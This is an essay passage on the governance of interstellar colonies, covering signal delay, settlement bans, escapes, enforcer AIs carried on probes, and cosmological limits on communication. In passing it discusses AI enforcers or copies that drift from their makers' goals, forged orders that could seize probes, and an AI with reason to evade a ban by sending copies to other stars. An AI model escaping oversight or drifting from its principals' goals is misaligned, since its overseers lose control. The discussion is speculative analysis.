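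Stone also disputes the assumption that defenders have the advantage. Countries take centuries to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy one within an hour, and Stone expects destruction to outpace defence as technology approaches its limits. Stone acknowledges that this is a minority view, and that defenders of star systems might have the advantage in the short term, perhaps until the inhabitants could use a star's entire output.

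MacAskill and Stone could both be right. A colony might be unable to capture any other star and still be able to start a disaster that destroyed all of them. For the centre, this would be worse than either situation alone, because it could neither retake a dangerous colony nor safely ignore it. Threats of punishment might not work either. Stone thinks the most likely motive for starting such a disaster would be to end enormous suffering, and someone with that motive would not expect to survive.

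One reader objected that a civilisation able to reach the stars would almost certainly have built a superintelligence first, and that it would govern the colonies and stop anyone from building such weapons. Stone replied that the first interstellar mission might leave before one was built. The superintelligence would also need distant parts that stayed loyal to it.

### Would the colonies live in fear?

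Torres's prediction that colonies beyond the reach of any government would arm against each other draws on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. According to *Thomas Hobbes in Space*, Hobbes thought that people without a common ruler would strike first to build a reputation, and that each act of violence would provoke another. He thought they could escape this only if everyone disarmed and accepted a state with a monopoly on force. In a 2018 journal article, Torres predicted that space colonies, with no such state above them, would be at war or constantly anxious about it.

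The astronomer Milan Ćirković answered Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He calls the case serious and well researched, but disagrees with most of it.

Ćirković first objects that aggression and territorial behaviour come from natural selection, which would no longer shape minds that design their successors. He accepts that different goals and ideologies could still cause conflict, but thinks Torres needs to show that these differences would lead to war. This objection is incomplete, because fear doesn't require inherited aggression. Two machines that wanted only to survive, each able to destroy the other with 1.1 years of warning, would have good reason to fear each other.

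Ćirković's argument about logistics is stronger. He thinks defenders would be orders of magnitude better at reconnaissance, supply and concentrating their forces, and could destroy whatever an invader came to steal. Even if colonists had settled 99% of the galaxy, billions of undefended stars would remain, so a civilisation that needed resources could find them more easily elsewhere. Religious or political movements might still want to conquer for their beliefs, but Ćirković expects them to send messages or software instead of armies, much as preachers now use television. This would reassure a centre less than it does him, because a message that changed a colony's goals would arrive at the speed of light, without warning.

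He also rejects Torres's claim that future weapons could destroy entire galaxies. Scattering the Milky Way's stars would take tens of millions of years and at least 6 × 10<sup>50</sup> joules, as much as converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy would release. But a weapon could wipe out the inhabitants without scattering the stars. Stone's disasters would need much less energy because they spread by themselves. Ćirković regards vacuum decay as pure speculation, since physicists have no complete theory that would settle whether it can happen.

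Ćirković also separates distances that Torres treats alike. He says that delays of minutes or hours within the solar system are trivial, and that delays of years or decades between nearby stars are comparable with those of ancient empires, especially if people live longer. He thinks only delays of thousands of years or more could have some of the consequences that Torres predicts. By that standard, a centre might hold an empire a few dozen light-years across. But the comparison with empires assumes that a local governor with an army can do what the centre cannot do from a distance, and the governor's aims may also drift from the centre's.

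### Hanson's case for a ban

A centre that could not control its colonies might prefer not to have any. Hanson's *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* predicts that a future world government will be strongly tempted to forbid interstellar settlement. He notes that human organisations have grown from foraging bands to states that enforce global norms through local laws, and thinks a much stronger global government is likely within centuries. People will want it to manage economic competition, overpopulation and the drift of values. Artificial life will make these problems more urgent because it can evolve much faster than humans.

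Independent colonies would threaten all these solutions. A colony could let its population explode, change its values or build industries that outcompeted those at home. It would also lower the status of the central government's leaders. The government would therefore want to control colonies tightly or prevent them.

Hanson thinks that signal delay would make tight control very hard, and that including colonists in government as equals would slow government dramatically. A single colony that escaped control and kept expanding could cancel out successful control everywhere else. The danger would grow with the number of colonies, the distance between them and the power of their technology. Banning settlement beyond some manageable limit could seem simpler.

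One reader considered sending each colony a governor and a large garrison instead. At 25 light-years, replacements and supplies would arrive generations after anyone asked for them, and the reader saw no reason for the garrison to keep obeying orders from so far away.

*AGI and Lock-in* also predicts that a dominant institution would prevent unauthorised departures. Hanson thinks the main drawback of a ban is that the civilisation would be at a great disadvantage if it ever met one that had kept expanding. He expects such a meeting in perhaps a billion years, too far off to weigh much against immediate worries. Ćirković makes the same objection to Torres, arguing that a civilisation confined to Earth would be an easy target for the warlike aliens Torres describes.

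Hanson also uses a ban on colonies to explain why aliens might visit Earth without colonising it. If aliens were behind some UFO sightings, he argues, they must have enforced the ban on themselves for millions of years, and might have come to impose it on us. Nobody has shown that any UFO is alien, so this is not evidence that a ban can last.

### Immortals who prefer to stay

Some civilisations might not need to ban colonies. Sagan and Newman thought that wise societies would refuse to build self-replicating probes, and they also argued that immortal beings would lose interest in the stars. *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (Nielsen, 2017) quotes their reasoning. Immortals would need stricter population control than mortals, and space travel would be more dangerous than staying at home. Those who did not care deeply about living as long as possible would gradually die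 out, leaving a civilisation with "a profound commitment to stasis".

Their argument covers only those who stay. Selection at home could remove adventurous people from the home population, but it would not affect the descendants of those who had left for other stars. Nielsen points out that people differ in how much risk they accept. If only 1% of humanity wanted to explore once ships could travel at nearly the speed of light, that would still be 70 million people.

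An AI would also have less to fear from travel than the immortals, because it could stay at home and send a copy of itself. If the ship were lost, it would lose only some equipment. Its reason for not sending a copy would be distrust of that copy, which Sagan and Newman did not consider.

### The rewards and the risk of one escape

A ban on colonies has to hold against people who would gain enormously by breaking it. Accelerating a 1,000-tonne probe to a tenth of the speed of light takes about 4.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules. If the probe's descendants surrounded a Sun-like star with solar collectors, they could gather about 27 trillion times that much energy every year.

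A colony could not easily send this energy home, but it could use it to do research and transmit the results. Suppose the star is ten light-years away. The flight takes 100 years, construction takes 50 and the first signal takes ten, so the people who paid for the probe wait 160 years. The table shows how much of the star's energy the colony would have to turn into something useful to them for the investment to break even at different interest rates. It assumes that energy has the same value in both places and ignores every expense except the launch energy.

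| Yearly interest rate | Present value of 1 dollar received in 160 years | Share of the star's energy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.9 cents | 1 part in 8 trillion |
| 7% | 0.002 cents | 1 part in 8 billion |
| 10% | 0.00002 cents | 1 part in 60 million |

Even if the true cost were thousands of times higher, the investment could be profitable at all three rates. But the colony would have to keep sending results for a long time, and a colony that had drifted might send nothing. A centre that wants a ban because it distrusts colonies would therefore also expect a lower return from settlement. Emigrants who want a new home, or an AI that wants copies of itself at other stars, don't need the colony to send anything back, so they would have the strongest reason to break the ban.

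A ban on colonies must also last. If the chance of a successful escape were one in 10,000 per year, at least one escape would be more likely than not after about 6,900 years. A reader of Hanson's post noted that thousands of people a year still escape North Korea, which has the strictest limits on emigration of any country. A central AI might watch its territory much more closely, but it would have to watch every group able to launch a probe, including its own parts.

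Whether one escape defeats the ban depends on how fast the fugitives travel. Suppose a probe leaves at a tenth of the speed of light and the centre notices 20 years later, when the probe is two light-years away. A pursuer at half the speed of light would catch it in five years, before the probe reached Proxima Centauri. If the probe left at 99% of the speed of light and the centre noticed after only a year, a pursuer at 99.9% would need 110 years to catch it. By then the probe could have landed at any of thousands of stars. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, the fugitives need only enough time to build their defences and launch a few probes of their own. The centre's pursuers would also be distant agents acting without supervision, which the ban was supposed to prevent.

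### Delays and guarded launches

Most recent proposals would postpone settlement or attach conditions to it rather than forbid it permanently. Stone would prefer to avoid interstellar travel until a system of government exists that could prevent a galactic disaster. Such a system would have to spread at least as fast as the colonists, know every way to cause a disaster, detect anyone preparing one, have the power to stop them, and be impossible to overthrow. Stone says this is close to a description of God, and thinks the system would probably need a superintelligence.

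There may be time to prepare. Stone cites a forecast with a median date of 2248 for the first crewed interstellar mission, though robotic probes could leave earlier. Faster ships launched later could also overtake a slow early mission, and its crew could then be invited to join the system, though they might refuse.

Stone's follow-up also considers permanent restrictions. One would keep each civilisation's resources below what it would need to cause a disaster, and rely on an enforcer strong enough to stop any that exceeded the limit. Several civilisations could get around this by pooling their resources. Another would send machines to collect energy from other stars without letting any independent mind live there. This would give a centre most of the material benefits of settlement without creating rivals, if machines simple enough to pose no threat could cope with places nobody had seen.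 Stone rejects staying in the solar system forever because that would give up too much of what the universe offers.

The most developed scheme for allowing colonies on conditions is Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), which builds on an idea from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only protects people and property and enforces contracts. Every probe that left the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent AI that enforced a short list of rules, such as bans on seizing others' property, destroying the universe and creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Colonists could otherwise govern themselves. The AI would monitor large industrial facilities and any new superintelligence, keep enough power to defeat every challenger, and stop any probe from leaving without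 a copy of itself.

The enforcer would live in the colony, so it could act within hours instead of decades, but it would have to stay loyal itself. The essay that proposes this enforcer says the idea should probably be opposed unless builders could guarantee that it would enforce only the agreed rules. Loyalty tests of the kind proposed for locked-in institutions might make this likely but could not guarantee it.

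Signal delay would still affect the rules, which the scheme lets legitimate authorities update, for instance when someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe. A warning from 1,000 light-years away would take 1,000 years to arrive, and a local scientist might make the same discovery before then. The enforcer would then have to decide for itself whether to forbid the research. That discretion could protect the colony from unforeseen dangers, but it could also let the enforcer forbid things that nobody had agreed to forbid.

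The proposal also raises the concern that identical enforcers would share any fault. Using several designs would prevent one fault from disabling them all, but it would raise the chance that at least one design was flawed. If each design independently had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, a single design would leave every colony unguarded with probability 1%. With ten designs, the chance that some colonies were unguarded would be 9.6%. Ten designs would be better if a rogue colony could harm only itself, because most of the others would remain safe. If one rogue colony could destroy all the rest, a single design would make that outcome almost ten times less likely.

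## Colonies that can never signal home

Some messages sent between distant galaxies never arrive, because the space ahead of them expands too quickly. An AI that sent probes far enough would never hear from many of the colonies they founded. Messages sent within a galaxy do arrive, though they may come too late to be useful.

### Why some messages never arrive

Groups of galaxies are moving apart at an increasing speed. Gravity keeps planets, galaxies and the groups themselves from expanding. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) works out what this means for signals under the standard model of cosmology. In that model, the distances between groups will eventually double every 12 billion years.

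Light travels at a constant speed, but the space it still has to cross keeps expanding. The figures here give distances as they are today, before further expansion. If expansion doubled distances every 12 billion years from now on, light sent today would cross about 8.7 billion light-years in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion, and 2.2 billion in the 12 billion after that. The total would never exceed 17.3 billion light-years. Space is currently expanding a little faster than this in proportion to its size, so Ord's total is 16.5 billion light-years.

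This distance is the causal horizon, which astronomers call the event horizon. A signal sent from Earth today will never reach a galaxy beyond it. Ord estimates that 20 billion galaxies lie inside the horizon, less than 5% of those astronomers can observe. The others are visible only because their light set out long ago. Each year the horizon shrinks by about one light-year on the map, which puts about three more galaxies out of reach.

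### Reaching a galaxy and hearing back

A galaxy that can receive a message from Earth may still be unable to answer it, because the horizon keeps shrinking while the message travels. Every journey uses up part of the 16.5 billion light-years, measured in today's distances, that light leaving now could ever cross.

Light leaving Earth today can cover at most about 16.5 billion light-years, measured in present-day distances. A message sent now to a galaxy ten billion light-years away would arrive in about 16 billion years, and the remaining 6.5 billion light-years would be too few for an answer to return. A message to a galaxy five billion light-years away would arrive in about six billion years, and the answer would reach Earth about 16 billion years from now. Earth could then send one more message, but no answer to it would ever get back.

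The farthest galaxy that could answer a message sent today is about 8.2 billion light-years away, half the farthest distance that a signal sent today could ever reach. Ord estimates that about two billion galaxies lie within this limit. No spacecraft could travel beyond it and still return.

An AI that stays within the Local Group, the 55 galaxies (including the Milky Way) that gravity holds together, will always be able to send signals between its colonies. After about 150 billion years, nothing leaving the Local Group will be able to reach any other group. Ord calls the time before this the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation.

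### Olson's limit

In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, the physicist S. Jay Olson (2022) calculated how much of a civilisation would end up unable to report to its home galaxy. His civilisation spreads in all directions and settles every galaxy it reaches. He makes four assumptions:

- Signals travel at the speed of light, and spacecraft travel more slowly.
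- The standard model of cosmology stays roughly valid. With his figures, the horizon is 16.6 billion light-years away.
- The frontier moves across the map at a constant speed v, a fraction of the speed of light. New colonies launch fresh probes at full speed, which makes this roughly true.
- No other civilisation gets in the way.

A probe that travels a distance R at speed v takes as long as light would take to cover R/v, so it uses up R/v of the budget. Each message between the colony and home then uses up R. If the two sides can exchange exactly n messages in turn, starting with the colony's first report, then

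R/v + nR = 16.6 billion light-years

The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so the share of the settled volume that can exchange at least n messages with home is

1 / (1 + nv)<sup>3</sup>

For a single report (n = 1), the share of the civilisation that can signal home falls to one half when (1 + v)<sup>3</sup> = 2, or v ≈ 0.26. If the frontier moves faster than 26% of the speed of light, most of the civilisation will never be able to signal home. As v approaches the speed of light, the share that cannot approaches seven-eighths.

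| Frontier speed (fraction of light speed) | Farthest colony (billion light-years) | Farthest colony able to signal home (billion light-years) | Share able to signal home | Share able to signal home and receive a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 75% | 58% |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 58% | 36% |
| 0.26 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 50% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 30% | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 13.3 | 7.4 | 17% | 6% |
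| 0.99 | 16.4 | 8.3 | 13% | 4% |

A civilisation expanding at 0.99 of the speed of light grows about 120 times as large as one expanding at 0.2, but only about 27 times as many of its colonies can signal home. A smaller share of colonies can therefore signal home, although any colony that could do so under slower expansion still can.

Nobody knows how fast such a frontier could move. Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, noted that researchers already regarded small interstellar probes travelling at 0.2 of the speed of light as practical. That speed is just below the threshold, although nobody has flown such a probe.

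Colonies inside the limit also lose contact eventually. Reports from a colony five billion light-years away will reach home only if sent within about the next 20 billion years, and the final ones would arrive ever more slowly and faintly. Closer colonies can exchange more messages with home. According to Olson, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, about six million light-years away, could exchange about 2,770 messages with the Milky Way, while the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, could exchange about 70.

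### Orders without reports

Olson's limit applies to messages travelling home. Messages sent outward can reach more distant colonies, because home can send them before the colony exists. Suppose the frontier moves at half the speed of light and founds a colony eight billion light-years away. The probe's journey uses up 16 billion of the 16.6 billion light-years that light can still cover, which leaves too little for a report to get home. But home can keep sending messages towards the colony for about the next 12 billion years, and all of them will eventually arrive.

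The centre could therefore broadcast general rules to colonies it would never hear from. It could not answer their questions, and it would never learn whether they had obeyed or even survived. Passing reports from colony to colony would not help, because a relayed message travels no faster than a direct one.

### Whether the horizon is permanent

The horizon exists only if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, as the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) explains. Physicists call the unknown cause of the acceleration dark energy, and the standard model assumes that its density never changes. Recent measurements have cast doubt on that assumption.

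The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) has measured distances across much of the observable universe. *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025) reports that these results, combined with other observations, favour a dark energy that changes over time, at more than three standard deviations. *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) shows that in the model usually fitted to these data, dark energy eventually stops accelerating the universe's expansion, but it calls the model's distant future odd and looks for more physically motivated alternatives. In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) fitted one such alternative and found a 93.8% preference for a future change that might end in the universe collapsing.

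The evidence could also be misleading. *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy* (Macpherson and Valogiannis, 2026) simulated a universe whose dark energy was constant on average. One of the 20 simulated observers still inferred values like DESI's because matter was unevenly spread around it.

If the acceleration ended and the expansion continued, light could eventually reach any galaxy, so every colony could signal home after a delay of many billions of years. If the universe collapsed, the time left before the end would limit how far signals could travel. Ord warns that his distances hold only if the standard model is at least roughly right.

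### Every galaxy in six hours

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a project in which a civilisation would decide almost everything at launch. It would dismantle Mercury in about 31 years, turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, and use the swarm's power to fire probes directly at every galaxy within reach. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that could build copies of itself, and most designs would include a rocket to slow the probe on arrival.

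| Method of slowing down | Launch speed (fraction of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies in reach | Probes launched | Energy (joules) | Time to launch them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 0.5 | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 231 million | 1.1 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 0.8 | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 1.4 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 6 hours |
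| Antimatter | 0.99 | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 5.3 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 2.3 hours |
| Expansion of space only | 0.99 | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 9.1 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 24 minutes |

The launch times assume that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into usable power and that the launchers waste half of that power. Forty of the fastest probes go to each galaxy, because dust would destroy most of them on the way. With a 500-tonne payload, the launches would take between 750 and 11,400 years.

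Armstrong and Sandberg think their weakest assumptions are those about dust and rocket efficiency. Ten times as much dangerous dust would make it difficult to reach anything outside the Local Group. Marinko's doubts about whether a probe could manufacture its own parts apply even more strongly to a machine weighing 30 grams.

These probes coast the whole way and the expansion of space slows them down, so Olson's percentages do not apply to them directly. The same budget calculation, with Armstrong and Sandberg's cosmological figures, suggests that about 80% of the galaxies reached by fission probes could signal home, compared with about half for fusion probes and about a fifth for antimatter probes. The threshold for coasting probes is therefore closer to 0.8 of the speed of light than to 0.26.

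### Instructions fixed at launch

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that sending a probe straight to each galaxy would keep the colonies similar and make the expansion easier to control centrally. Each probe would send copies to the stars around it after it arrived, so there may be only two steps between the founders and any colony. Hanson's race needs many generations of colonists.

The centre would have to exercise that control before launch. A fusion probe would take about 7.5 million years to reach the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, and its first report would take another six million to come back. By then all the other probes would have been travelling for 13.5 million years, carrying any flaw in their common design towards 762 million galaxies.

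The centre could still send a correction. Radio travels faster than the probes, so a message sent at that point would overtake any probe bound for a galaxy more than about 54 million light-years away, which includes nearly all the probes. But to avoid dust, the design packs each probe into a cross-section of one square centimetre during flight, which leaves little room for an antenna. The centre would probably have to repeat the correction for billions of years, until the probes had landed and built receivers. The probes would also have to accept new orders from home, which would give a forger a way to take control of them.

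It would be safer for the centre to send a few probes to nearby galaxies first, wait 13.5 million years for their reports, and then launch the rest. Ord calculates that waiting ten million years would lose only about 0.2% of the reachable galaxies, so this delay would lose about 0.3%. He considers such a wait worthwhile if it improves the chance of success, or the quality of what the civilisation does in each galaxy, by more than the fraction lost.

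The centre might not have 13.5 million years if it feared that someone else would launch first. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a group fleeing a dominant power could leave too fast for any later pursuer to catch it. To prevent this, the dominant power might send "police probes" to most of the reachable universe, even if it had no other use for the territory. These probes would have to recognise and stop fugitives on their own judgement. The centre would never know whether probes too far away to signal home had stopped anyone or become a threat themselves.

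Ord thinks civilisations should use the era of connection to keep their outposts' goals in harmony and set the outposts on a good course before contact ends. A speaker on an 80,000 Hours podcast page about Sandberg's work similarly suggests that people should decide what ought to be true for all their descendants before those descendants are too dispersed to coordinate.

### What each kind of unity loses

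A single mind cannot include a colony that can never send a signal home, because nothing the colony thinks can influence the rest. Losing such colonies may reduce the mind's computing capacity less than it seems. Ord considers a calculation shared among two billion galaxies, each of which would have to send its results home before contact ended. Colder computers need less energy, and the universe is cooling, so a single galaxy that waited 500 billion years might compute as much as a billion galaxies that had to finish early. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel have questioned the benefit of waiting.

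A singleton loses both powers in Bostrom's definition over colonies beyond Olson's limit, because the centre can neither detect threats there nor respond to them. But nothing that happens in those colonies can harm the centre. Even vacuum decay, the worst of the disasters Stone worries about, could never reach home from there. The colony's neighbours would still be at risk until the era of isolation. Ord expects the separation to make civilisation as a whole more robust, and perhaps to allow each outpost more freedom.

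A shared goal can survive only if the makers built it in correctly, the stored instructions are copied accurately, and values within each expedition stay stable. Nobody at home could correct a colony that drifted after losing contact, so the colony would have to detect the drift itself.

The centre's goal determines whether it would found such colonies. Olson considers an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an AI that cares only about its home planet. It might still settle other galaxies to gather resources for research and defence, but a colony that could never send anything back would be worthless to it, so it would stop at the distance beyond which nothing could return. If it expanded at close to the speed of light, it would leave up to seven-eighths of the reachable volume unsettled. An AI that wanted something to exist everywhere, such as happy lives, would keep expanding past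 that distance.

Expansion could also continue if each new colony had its own reasons to settle the next galaxy. Olson notes that such expansion would survive any amount of drift. A civilisation's steady spread across the universe would therefore not show that its parts still shared a goal.

### Fragments of what?

Bostrom's definition allows for many singletons if they are out of causal contact, so distant colonies could each be one. During the era of connection, however, there is no clear place to draw the boundaries between them. If three colonies lay in a line today, each ten billion light-years from the next, the middle one could signal both of the others, but the two at the ends, 20 billion light-years apart, could never signal each other. If one end colony attacked the middle one today, the colony at the other end would never hear about it. The boundaries would become clear only in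 the era of isolation, when each group of galaxies is alone.

Calling such colonies fragments is also odd, since a fragment is a piece of something that was once whole. A colony beyond Olson's limit could never exchange messages with the other colonies, though it shares an origin and perhaps a goal with them. *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, a paper on probability and the number of observers, suggests that observers beyond the event horizon might as well live in a separate universe.

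Colonies that kept their makers' goal might still count as one agency in Bostrom's broad sense. Colonies that can never affect each other also have few coordination problems, because they cannot fight, race for the same star or spoil each other's plans.

Whether the separation matters depends on the goal. If the aim is to create as many happy lives as possible, the total is the same whether or not the colonies ever meet. If the aim is to solve as many different mathematical problems as possible, two isolated colonies might spend billions of years on the same ones. Their makers could prevent this by giving each probe its own list of problems before launch.
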